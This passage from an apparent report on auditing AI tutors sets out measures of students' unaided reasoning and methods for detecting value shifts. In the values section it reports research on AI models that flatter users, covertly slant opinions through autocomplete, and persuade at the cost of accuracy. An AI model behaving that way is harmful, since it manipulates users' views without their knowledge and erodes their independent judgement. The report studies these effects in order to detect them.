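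Weidlich, Gašević, Drachsler and colleagues (2025) had already criticised the same meta-analysis in *ChatGPT in education. An effect in search of a cause*. They argue that researchers can interpret an effect only if they describe exactly what the AI group did and what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority of the studies they checked met all three conditions. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights*, a commentary on two meta-analyses, reports that 12% of the underlying studies used standardised achievement tests and 10% used real-life outcomes such as course grades. A large pooled effect may therefore be very weak evidence of what students can do alone.

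Satisfaction and self-rated learning are even easier to collect. A questionnaire can measure students' opinions consistently, but using AI seems to inflate those opinions. Microsoft's *Learning Outcomes with GenAI in the Classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, describes students who learned Python with a language model and then rated their skills above what their graded final assignment showed. In another experiment, in which people had to improve a toy, the more useful they found ChatGPT, the more they overestimated the quality and originality of their work. A harmful tutor could therefore get better ratings than a harmless one.

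Students' overestimates of their own learning are worth measuring separately, because students who wrongly think they have mastered something see no reason to practise it. An auditor could ask students to predict their marks just before an unaided test and compare the predictions with the results.

Time on task and engagement can be measured exactly but are hard to interpret. A student who finishes in half the time may have understood faster or copied, and an open window doesn't mean anyone is reading. Timing is more useful for ruling things out. In their reading experiment, Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the text that quickly.

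### Help-seeking in the logs

Records of what students ask the tutor are the best available evidence about A. They could also give early warning, since a shift from "why is this wrong?" to "what's the answer?" may show up weeks before any test. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study with logic puzzles, separates how often and when people ask the AI from how much effort they keep putting into the puzzle themselves. Two students may ask for help equally often, but if only one of them always tries first, message counts won't show this important difference.

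Someone has to sort the messages into categories, and this is easy to do badly. Fan classified 2,644 descriptions of work tasks by the kind of thinking each required, using only the leading verb. Two people who read a sample of the full descriptions agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between the verb rule and human judgement was only 0.49. An auditor who searched messages for the word "explain" could make the same mistake, because "explain question 4 with full working" may just be a request for the answer.

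Even accurate labels for conversations can't establish harm. Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, classified about 47% of 574,740 student conversations as "direct", meaning that students gave an instruction and took the output with little further engagement. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that these labels don't show what students learned. Students who mostly ask for answers may have been weaker or less interested to begin with. Logs also cover only one tool, and students may also use another chatbot.

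### Course grades

Grades matter to students and universities, and an auditor can get them without setting a new test. But a grade usually combines homework with exams. If students do their homework with AI, part of the grade measures how well they perform with its help, so a tutor that weakens their reasoning might still raise the grade.

Fan ran into this problem with StudyChat, a public dataset that links 181 university students' chatbot conversations to their course grades. The students scored substantially higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams, where they could not. The exams also differed from the assignments in format, timing and stakes, so Fan could not attribute the gap to AI.

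Grades also depend on who does the marking. Fan cites research on open-ended answers in which adding a teacher's marking history to the student's answer improved predictions of the grade. Where teachers grade on a curve, grades would not show a loss shared by the whole class. Marks from a supervised exam that every school sets in the same way avoid most of these problems, and an auditor who can get those marks separately should ignore the overall grade.

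An auditor who sees only unsupervised test scores could report progress even when students do worse under supervision. Fan reports that Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students did worse on supervised retention tests and better on unsupervised ones.

### Unaided tests

A supervised test without AI measures K1 most directly, and it is fairly easy to make reliable. Fan cites research in which a language model marked open-ended answers, and as few as fourteen questions met the usual standards of reliability.

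The timing of a test affects what it measures. Psychologists distinguish performance during practice from learning, which lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Either can improve without the other, and practice that feels harder often produces learning that lasts longer. A test given minutes after a session partly measures what students still have fresh in mind, so a tutor that explains clearly may appear effective even if students forget the explanation within a week. An immediate test can also overstate a tutor's harm, because students who have just lost access to the tutor may be briefly annoyed or disoriented. It suits a trial of one lesson, but it can't show a gradual decline in students' reasoning unless the auditor repeats it over the year.

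A delayed test removes the effects of freshness and annoyance. Barcaui's trial in Brazil gave students a surprise test after 45 days, and Fan puts the ChatGPT group's deficit at 11 percentage points. The surprise was important because students who expect a test can revise for it and make up the deficit. However, some students will miss a delayed test, and if the weakest of the tutor's users are more likely to be absent, the loss will look too small. Lessons taken in the meantime also add noise to both groups' results. A school audit can handle these problems more easily than a laboratory study because the students come back every term.

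Transfer problems come closest to what most people mean by independent reasoning. A student who has practised percentage discounts might have to decide which of two phone contracts is cheaper, with nothing in the question to suggest a method. If a tutor has been choosing the method all year, the student is likely to struggle with this problem, even if they still do well on familiar exercises. The two kinds of result can differ. In a trial of 117 students that Fan describes, ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to their knowledge gain or transfer.

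There is no agreed scale for how unfamiliar a transfer problem is. If the problems are too similar to the exercises, they test memory, and if they are too different, nearly everyone fails and the scores can't distinguish the groups. An auditor can address this by piloting the problems with other students and including several degrees of unfamiliarity. Scores may also depend heavily on general ability and reading skill, which is one reason to test students before they get the tutor.

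People with no stake in the tutor should write these tests, since studies tend to report larger effects on tests made by developers.

### General tests of critical thinking

Several tests are meant to measure reasoning itself. The Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which some law firms use to choose recruits, has multiple-choice questions on drawing inferences, recognising assumptions and evaluating arguments. The Cornell Critical Thinking Tests are also multiple choice, with one version for schoolchildren and another for older students and adults. In the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, people write a response to an everyday situation and then choose among set answers.

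General critical thinking tests are appealing because they are independent of any school subject and any tutor's developer. They are long enough to give fairly stable averages for groups, although the written part of the Halpern test depends on consistent marking.

A few months of tutoring would probably hardly change scores on a general reasoning test such as the Watson-Glaser. General reasoning develops through years of schooling, reading and conversation, and a mathematics tutor is a small part of that. Suppose the tutor lowers students' scores by 0.2 SD on the topics they practised, and a fifth of that loss carries over to general reasoning. Scores on the general test would fall by 0.04 SD, and a trial would need 5,000 students in each group to detect the difference, compared with 200 for a test on the topics themselves. An unchanged Watson-Glaser average after one term would therefore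 give an auditor almost no evidence about whether the tutor was safe.

Multiple-choice tests also do not measure whether students notice that there is anything to question, a habit they may lose if they rely on a chatbot. Each question already isolates an argument and includes an instruction to look for a flaw. These tests make more sense in an audit that follows many students for several years and covers a tutor that helps with essays and discussion as well as mathematics.

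### Persistence on hard problems

A tutor could leave students' knowledge intact but make them quicker to give up. Liu and colleagues measured this by how often people skipped a problem, which they describe as a measure of motivation "independent of ability". That claim is hard to accept, because someone who can't solve a three-step fraction problem has a good reason to skip it, especially when skipping has the same consequences as a wrong answer.

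Their measure was also coarse. There were only three final problems, and participants in both groups rarely skipped one, so the comparison depended on a small number of people.

Persistence is still worth measuring in an audit, because months of instant answers could plausibly change it. Liu and colleagues suggest that people get used to seeing tasks done in seconds, which makes ordinary effort feel excessive, and that they never find out what they could have done alone. Both effects should grow with use, though no one has tested this over months. A better measure would use more problems, all hard but within the student's reach, on several days and with marks at stake. It would record how many approaches students tried as well as how long they worked, because staring at a problem for ten minutes shows little more persistence than skipping it.

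### Brain recordings

The best-known claim that AI weakens thinking comes from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 54 people wrote essays over three sessions, with one group using ChatGPT, one using a search engine and one using no tools. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different electrodes were less closely related. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, with ChatGPT users writing without tools and people who had used no tools writing with ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity did not fully recover.

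In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that Kosmyna and colleagues' study needed about 159 participants. They also question whether the study corrected properly for running up to 1,000 statistical tests, which would otherwise produce many false positives. Their most important objection is that lower connectivity might reflect a different strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation rather than less thinking. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* adds that connectivity rose when people who had written alone switched to a chatbot, the opposite of what one would expect if AI simply reduced mental effort.

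Reliability is also poor, particularly with equipment a school could use. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), an EEG study of people programming with AI, warns that wearable headsets give noisier signals than laboratory ones and that brain data vary from day to day. In *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), a small study of high school students, the differences between ways of using AI could easily have been due to chance, and the differences between students mattered more.

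The main problem is that a brain recording made while someone writes with ChatGPT measures A at best, and better equipment would not change that. Few people doubt that a person who has an essay written for them does less of the work. Whether that person later reasons less well is a question about K1, which a written test can measure more cheaply. No one has shown how much brain connectivity a student would have to lose before it affected their schoolwork.

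### Does unaided skill still matter?

Someone might object that unaided tests are out of date because adults will have AI whenever they need to think hard, so the tests recreate conditions that now rarely occur. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation fails because people can use a chatbot outside the exam hall. If a student with AI reasons better than earlier students did alone, a lower K1 may be acceptable, just as becoming slower at long division was, and students could use the time they save for something more valuable.

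Bauer and colleagues argue that checking what an AI says, which is the usual advice, takes knowledge of the subject, because language models can produce plausible statements that are false or biased. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) builds a mathematical model around a similar idea. It defines cognitive capital as the unaided ability to reason, verify and apply knowledge, and cognitive debt as the stock of AI-assisted work that a person could not have reproduced, verified or corrected. By these definitions, someone may hand in excellent work while their debt grows, and discover the debt only when the AI makes a mistake.

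But this reply gets weaker as models improve. If the AI is right far more often than the person checking it, the person's corrections may make the work worse.

Liu and colleagues have a better argument, about children rather than adults. They argue that pupils need to understand fractions to learn algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions for them, and that critical reasoning depends in the same way on reading comprehension. Unlike an adult, who usually has the skill already, a child who delegates it may never learn it or the skills that build on it. Calculators let pupils move on to harder work that the machine couldn't do. Fan doubts that this is still possible, because students now delegate much of the harder work too. In Anthropic's data on student conversations, creating accounted for 39.8% and analysing for 30.2%, far more than simpler tasks such as recall.

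Even when an AI's answers are accurate, people still have to decide what to ask, whether an answer suits their circumstances and aims, and whether it leans towards a conclusion they would reject on reflection. If they leave those decisions to the AI too, they have no independent way to notice if it is steering them.

This is a strong case for keeping some unaided skills, but it doesn't show which ones. Liu's experiments do not test whether losing a basic skill prevents students from developing a more advanced one, and the answer probably differs between fractions, spelling and first drafts. So the objection still limits what an audit may count as harm, and a drop in a skill that the school has agreed students may lose is not a reason to withdraw a tutor.

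An audit could also test the disputed point directly by giving students an AI's answer with a planted error and asking them to find the error without any other AI. If the same students also solved ordinary problems alone, the auditor could see whether skill at solving predicts skill at checking. Where it doesn't, and no later skill depends on being able to solve such problems, there is much less reason to insist on testing solving unaided.

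### A core set of measures

| Measure | What it reflects | Reliability | How it can mislead | Could months of tutoring move it? | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted performance | Student and tutor together | Often high | Rises when the model improves | Yes, without any learning | For comparison only |
| Satisfaction, self-rated learning | Opinion | Consistent but biased | Users overrate what they learned | Yes, often upwards | Only to measure overconfidence |
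| Time and engagement | Activity | Exact | Speed may mean skill or copying | Yes | Supporting |
| Help-seeking in logs | Who does the thinking | Depends on checked categories | Misses other chatbots | Yes, possibly early | Supporting |
| Course grades | Mixture of homework and exams | Varies with the marker | AI-written homework raises them | Yes, in either direction | Weak, unless from supervised exams |
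| Immediate unaided test | Fresh knowledge | Good with enough questions | Misses forgetting | Yes, if repeated | Supporting |
| Delayed unaided test | Lasting knowledge and skill | Good with enough questions | Absent students, revision | Yes | Core |
| Transfer problems | Choosing and adapting methods | Moderate | Too familiar or too remote | Yes | Core |
| General critical-thinking tests | Broad reasoning | Fair to good for groups | No change may mean an insensitive test | Barely | Multi-year audits only |
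| Persistence | Willingness to keep trying | Low with few problems | Skipping may be sensible | Plausibly, but untested | Experimental |
| Brain recordings | Brain activity during a task | Low with school equipment | No agreed link to skill | Unknown | None |

An audit would center on a supervised, unaided test that combines familiar problems with transfer problems. Students would take one version before they get the tutor to measure K0, a second at the end of the year to measure K1, and a third some weeks into the next year to measure K1 again after a delay. The comparison group would take the same tests on the same days. Fan recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 SD, which requires testing thousands of students.

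Auditors would use help-seeking logs alongside the test to see how students had used the tutor, and a few problems with planted AI errors to see whether students could check its work. None of this has to take much class time. Auditors need group averages rather than a mark for each child, so they can give different students different parts of a long test, as PISA does.

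## How a tutor could shift students' values, and how to measure it

A reasoning test taken without the tutor would not detect a change in students' political or moral views. A student could solve every problem alone and still have picked up a slanted view of immigration from a year of essay help. Researchers have hardly studied whether AI tutors cause such changes. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which adults wrote with a biased assistant or talked to a persuasive chatbot, and from a change to Chinese school textbooks. An auditor would have to decide which shifts count as harm and how to measure them in a school.

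### How a tutor could influence students' views

A tutor can shift students' values least visibly through the facts it chooses and how it frames them. An accurate account of a strike may lead with the strikers' wages or with the disruption to the city. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested this on 1,912 Americans. Participants read accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to act as a historian and teacher. When GPT-4o had no political instructions, its readers' opinions on questions such as whether strikes are appropriate were 0.14 SD more liberal than those of Wikipedia's readers. Deliberately liberal framing moved opinions by 0.28 SD. Conservative framing moved them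 0.13 SD the other way, mainly among readers who were already conservative.

This experiment is the closest to ordinary homework, because nobody asked GPT-4o to slant its default summaries. The effect is small, about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and Shu and colleagues measured it right after people read two short texts. They compared the summaries with Wikipedia, so the result can't establish which of the two sources is slanted.

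A tutor could also shift students' values through its feedback on essays. It might ask for more evidence whenever a student argues for lower immigration and praise the structure whenever a student argues for higher immigration. Each comment could be reasonable, yet over a year students would learn that arguing for lower immigration takes more work. An auditor could look for this by comparing drafts from before and after the feedback. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of flattering AI, has a suitable design. In one part, 198 people wrote emails with an assistant that could comment but not rewrite, and the researchers kept the first and final drafts.

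A flattering tutor praises whatever each student already thinks, so it pushes different students in different directions. A student whose tutor always agrees with their half-formed opinion has little reason to examine it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 11 leading models affirmed users' positions nearly 50% more often than people did. Participants trusted the flattering answers more and often called the models "objective" or "fair".

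Students may also adopt a view because they trust the source. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. People probably hold moral views more firmly than impressions of faces. But students have good reason to trust a tutor that has been right about algebra all year, and they may also trust it on politics, where it hasn't shown that it is reliable.

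Age affects this trust in mixed ways. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research in which older children were less inclined to treat machines as people but more inclined to believe the information they provided, and other research in which school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were. Among adults, suspicion weakens a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an experiment with 2,144 people, a chatbot was less able to talk people out of a misconception if the researchers had told them it was biased against their party.

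### Writing with a biased assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an early experiment that asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences about social media's effect on society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions leaned for or against social media, while a control group wrote alone. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

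*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people in which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others extended this work. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some saw phrases in favour of testing appear as they typed and could accept them with the tab key. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's than those of people who wrote alone. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions moved less, so the arguments alone don't explain the whole shift. People may partly infer what they think from what they have just written, although even the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions moved towards the assistant's view.

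In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's, while the control group's did not. Most people noticed nothing, and three quarters of those who saw the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. An auditor who waited for students to complain would probably miss this kind of slant.

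Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a better result when people read a general warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A warning may help more against an argument than against a phrase that appears in the middle of one's own sentence, but this is a guess. Schools should not assume that an on-screen disclaimer will protect students.

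The researchers built the bias into these assistants, so the experiments show what a slanted tutor could do. Finding out whether a particular tutor is slanted requires testing its answers, for example with matched requests from opposite sides of an issue.

### Conversations meant to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group. A model told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point.

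Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found smaller shifts, of 2.5 to 4 points, and no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message.

Facts seem to account for much of AI's persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters whom the researchers paid to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words, against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it tied with debaters who had since received coaching. AI's advantage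 was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, which would include many students.

These numbers don't transfer directly to tutoring. The researchers paid adults to discuss one issue, and the models were instructed to persuade them. A tutor normally isn't, so a single homework session should have a much smaller effect, but a student may return to the tutor hundreds of times.

### A change of textbooks

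The best evidence on prolonged exposure predates AI. Between 2004 and 2010 China introduced new high school politics textbooks, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs, and different provinces switched in different years. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates, some of whom had studied the old books and some the new. The researchers could not simply compare the two groups, because they came from different provinces and age groups. They used a method called difference in differences, which in its simplest form is

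effect = change between year groups where the books changed − change between the same year groups where they did not

The subtraction removes lasting differences between provinces, along with any change in opinion that affected a whole year group across the country.

The new books moved students' views of government, democracy and markets by about 0.1 to 0.2 SD in the intended direction. Students trusted officials more, saw China as more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, which suggests that the books' content, rather than a general rise in trust, explains their greater trust in officials. The government also wanted to change students' sense of national and ethnic identity and their attitudes to the environment, but identity barely moved and environmental attitudes shifted, if anything, in the opposite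 direction to the one intended.

Cantoni and colleagues also calculated persuasion rates, meaning the share of people who adopt a view because of the books, out of those who would not otherwise have held it:

persuasion rate = effect ÷ share who would not otherwise hold the view

If 40% of students would have held a view anyway and 46% hold it with the new books, the rate is 10%, because the 6-point increase is a tenth of the 60% who would not otherwise have held it. The median rate across the survey was 8%, the top of the 3% to 8% range that an earlier study estimated for Fox News's influence on American viewers.

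The effect could be larger among Peking University students than elsewhere because they learn textbooks exceptionally well, or smaller because they have a reputation for being critical of the government. Even so, a tutor that students use for homework would probably not move opinions further in a year than three years of compulsory textbooks did, so an audit should be able to detect a shift of 0.1 SD. For that shift to be two standard errors from zero, the audit would need about 800 students in each group, and more if it assigned whole classes rather than individual students.

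### What studies of students have measured

Research on students has mostly measured things other than their values. *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 133 studies and sorted their effects by three purposes of education that the philosopher Gert Biesta distinguishes. Of the 188 effects, 123 concerned qualification (gaining knowledge and skills), 54 subjectification (becoming someone who thinks and acts independently) and 11 socialisation (joining a community and adopting its norms).

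The average effects on the two neglected purposes were 0.75 SD for socialisation and 0.65 SD for subjectification. The socialisation studies measured outcomes such as willingness to communicate and taking part in group work, while the subjectification studies measured motivation, confidence, enjoyment and how well students managed their own learning. Huang and colleagues' scheme for classifying outcomes does not list moral or political views. A student could become keener and more confident while absorbing a moral or political slant, and these studies would record only the improvement. About four fifths of the studies took place in universities.

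*Agora* (2026) comes closer. In this experiment, 44 students practised finding common ground on policy questions such as the minimum wage, with AI characters based on real people's views. Students with the full version of the tool reported seeing other perspectives better, and they acknowledged those perspectives more in the statements they wrote. The study is small and relies partly on students' own ratings, but it suggests that an audit of values should look for benefits too.

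### When a changed opinion counts as harm

An audit that treated every change in students' opinions as damage would penalise good teaching, which ought to change some of them. In *The association between personal interest and critical thinking*, about 80 people read counterarguments to their view on whether Italy should build a bridge to Sicily, and 37% revised it. Those who had scored higher on critical thinking were more likely to revise their view (a correlation of 0.42).

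Philosophers of education have tried to separate teaching from indoctrination by looking at the teacher's intention, the content, the method or the student's resulting state of mind. Intention is little help in judging an AI tutor, because its slant may be an accident of training. Content is not enough, because a teacher can indoctrinate children with the truth. For example, a child who has only recited that slavery is wrong has no answer when someone clever argues the opposite. That leaves the method and the resulting state of mind. On this account, indoctrination bypasses students' judgement and leaves them with beliefs that no longer respond to evidence.

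A concern for autonomy supports a similar conclusion. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that adults should not close off choices that a child will later be entitled to make. A tutor that fixes a 13-year-old's political views through repetition closes off such a choice, even if the child would have reached the same views as an adult.

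An audit could test this account, though such a test would be new for AI tutors. The auditor would randomly assign students to two versions of a tutor that give the same facts and arguments in a different order and with different emphasis. If the groups end up with different opinions, the facts and arguments can't explain the difference, because both groups received the same ones. The list of arguments in the first autocomplete experiment was a rough version of this check.

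When one version of the tutor leaves out the main argument against a policy, the auditor also needs to show students that argument afterwards and ask for their views again. If the gap between the groups' views closes, the omission caused it and students still respond to reasons, so a school can repair the damage. If the gap remains, students may have become attached to a view they never had a fair chance to assess, or they may have weighed the late argument and found it weak. Asking them to explain the argument's force in their own words would help distinguish these cases.

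This test would detect some framing in any tutor, because every explanation has an order and an emphasis. Framing counts as steering only if it shifts students' values systematically. If a tutor presented each side first equally often, its framing effects would largely cancel out across students.

Students' sense that they learned something is weak evidence that a tutor informed them rather than just persuaded them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of models and types of conversation. The combinations from which people said they learned most also tended to shift their attitudes most (a correlation of 0.87). In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an auditor would need to check what the tutor claimed, and what it left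 out, before accepting that students had simply learned.

### Can a tutor be neutral?

The Brazilian educator Paulo Freire argued that no education is neutral, and many philosophers agree. A tutor that asks for evidence, expects courtesy towards opponents and assumes that girls will study physics is promoting values. Deciding which questions deserve to be presented from two sides is also a value judgement. If Freire is right, an auditor who looks for a tutor without values will never find one, and may mistake the majority's values for neutrality.

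Others hold that a tutor should stay neutral on contested questions. German civic education has followed the Beutelsbach consensus since 1976, which forbids teachers to overwhelm pupils with an opinion and requires them to present topics that are controversial in scholarship and politics as controversial. English law similarly requires schools to present opposing political views in a balanced way.

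A tutor cannot be neutral about everything, as Freire argued, but it may still be able to present both sides of the abortion debate equally well. It is harder to decide which questions a tutor should treat as open. The philosopher Michael Hand would treat a question as open only if people can hold opposing answers without being unreasonable. By that standard, a tutor should teach that human activity is warming the climate, even if some politicians deny it, but should leave open how much to spend on slowing it. Treating every publicly disputed question as open would be easier, but it would let any loud group make a tutor present a settled fact as uncertain. Hand's standard, however, gives considerable power to whoever decides what is reasonable.

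The case for neutrality is stronger for an AI tutor than for a teacher. Pupils meet dozens of teachers whose leanings differ and partly cancel out. If most pupils use the same few chatbots, the same leaning can reach all of them in every subject. An auditor should therefore agree on a list of contested questions with the school before measuring anything, and should expect parents to dispute the list.

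### Attitude scales and indirect questions

The simplest measure is an attitude scale, on which students rate their agreement with several statements before they get the tutor and again at the end of the year. The comparison group has to answer too, because people also change their minds without a tutor. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59% of those who talked to a chatbot that always disagreed with them changed their opinion, but so did 31% of those who talked to a balanced one.

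The choice of topics matters as much as the scale. In the Italian study, only 5% of participants changed their view on the death penalty, compared with 37% on the bridge. A survey limited to long-running, bitter controversies could miss a tutor that shapes opinions on newer or more local questions. The auditor also needs to combine responses to several statements on each topic into one score to limit false alarms.

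Students may give the answers they think the school wants, which is known as social desirability bias. If both groups do this equally, the difference between them is unaffected. But the tutor might teach students what sounds acceptable without changing what they think. Cantoni and colleagues faced the same problem when studying the effects of new textbooks. They used opinion questions that did not resemble exam questions, then checked how the answers were distributed. On trust in local government, the most common answer stayed at 3 out of 5, while the share choosing 4 rose by nearly 12 percentage points. If students had been reciting a new "correct" answer, their responses would more likely have clustered on it.

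Auditors can also disguise the purpose of a question by mixing it in with questions on unrelated topics, as the autocomplete researchers did. A list experiment estimates how many students agree with a sensitive statement without revealing which ones. Half the students see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement.

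The privacy that a list experiment gives students makes its estimates much less precise. Suppose 2,000 students have the tutor, 2,000 do not, and about half of them agree with any given statement. A shift of about 3 percentage points would be two standard errors from zero if students were asked directly, but a list experiment would need a shift of about 13 points. It therefore suits only a very large audit or a topic on which students clearly won't answer honestly.

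Asking students about their views is a better measure than inferring them from essays written with AI, which partly reflect the AI's views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults could edit AI-written paragraphs until they reflected their own opinions, but they changed only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in small ways.

### Choices and opposing arguments

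People's actions can change separately from their attitudes. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one study and 19.7 points in another. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. An audit that used only attitude scales could therefore miss a tutor that made students on one side more likely to act without changing their opinions.

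An auditor could let students choose which of two charities receives a small class donation, or which article to read next, but should not ask children to sign petitions. Charity and article choices are easy to record, but a single choice is a noisy measure and may depend on what a student's friends choose. Behaviour can also reveal a change in values only if students have a chance to act on them. Cantoni and colleagues found no clear change in political activity, perhaps because their students had few chances to vote.

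A more promising measure is how well students can argue each side of a question. The auditor assigns each student a side at random, and the student writes the best case for it without AI. Markers score the essays without knowing who had the tutor. Suppose students with the tutor average 14 out of 20 when they argue for a policy and 10 when they argue against it, while the comparison group averages 12 on both. The tutor has left its users better equipped to argue for the policy than against it. This measure shows whether students have the means to judge the question for themselves, but not whether their opinions have moved.

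Practising with an AI does not necessarily help people understand opposing views. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who argued against their own view with a chatbot scored 0.53 SD lower on understanding the other side than people who did so in an ordinary essay. The researchers measured this straight afterwards, so the effect may have been brief.

### When the average hides the change

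A tutor can change many students' opinions without moving the average. Imagine ten students who rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, with an average of 50. One tutor always steers the discussion towards a compromise, and each student moves halfway to 50. Another flatters the students, and each ends up 20% further from 50.

| | Ten students' ratings | Average | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 50 | 24.5 |
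| After the compromising tutor | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 50 | 12.2 |
| After the flattering tutor | 2, 14, 26, 38, 50, 50, 62, 74, 86, 98 | 50 | 29.4 |

A comparison of averages would miss the effects of both tutors. The compromising tutor moved students by an average of 10 points each and halved the spread of opinion in the class, while the flattering tutor pushed the two ends of the class further apart.

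Checking only the students with the strongest views would be unreliable. Students who give an extreme answer once are likely to give a milder one next time, because answers vary from day to day. Other students' answers become more extreme for the same reason, so the spread of the whole group's answers stays about the same unless students' views have changed.

If opinions follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, about 400 students in each group are enough to put a 10% difference in spread two standard errors from zero, so one class is far too small. Narrowing is not always harmful, since students who started with different factual mistakes should converge once they learn the facts. It is more worrying on questions the school listed as contested, especially if students also get worse at arguing for the positions that have disappeared.

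### How long a shift lasts

Most of these experiments measured opinions within minutes. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from their British experiment again after a month, 36% to 42% of the original shift remained. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that shifts in moral judgements had grown after two weeks. That study had only 53 participants, so the much larger British experiment is a better guide.

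The effect of a school year of tutoring is uncertain even if an auditor knows how much a shift in opinion fades in the first month. Suppose a tutor shifts opinions by 2 points each month for nine months, and 40% of each shift remains a month later. A month after the last shift, the total is about 1.3 points if each shift keeps shrinking at that rate, but 7.2 points if the part that survives the first month is permanent. A single follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities. An auditor would have to measure students' opinions several times during the year and again after the summer holiday, when many students will have used the tutor less.

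### Legal limits on asking pupils

In the United States, the Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment restricts surveys about eight sensitive subjects, including the political and religious beliefs of pupils and their parents. A parent must first give written consent if pupils are required to take the survey as part of a programme that the federal Department of Education funds. For other surveys on these subjects, schools that receive the department's money must notify parents and let them withdraw their child. Parents may also inspect the questions.

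The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bars organisations from processing data that reveal a person's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, though a pupil may not feel free to refuse a school. Research with legal safeguards is another. Anonymous answers fall outside the regulation, but a before-and-after survey has to link each student's two sets of answers, and the code used to link them usually means the data still count as personal.

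Random assignment can avoid part of the problem. With large random groups, an auditor can ask anonymous questions once, at the end of the year, and compare both the averages and the spread. The comparison is less precise without students' earlier answers. If those answers would have correlated at 0.7 with the later ones, the auditor needs roughly twice as many students to compare averages. The essays on assigned sides are even easier to justify, because a student who argues for a randomly assigned position reveals nothing about what they or their parents believe.

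If an audit does need parents' consent, auditors should get it before randomly assigning students to use the tutor or not. Otherwise parents may decide differently once they know which group their child is in, and the two groups will no longer be comparable. Even then, the results apply only to children whose parents agreed, and parents with strong political or religious views may be the most likely to refuse.

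## Why education studies report effects that are too large

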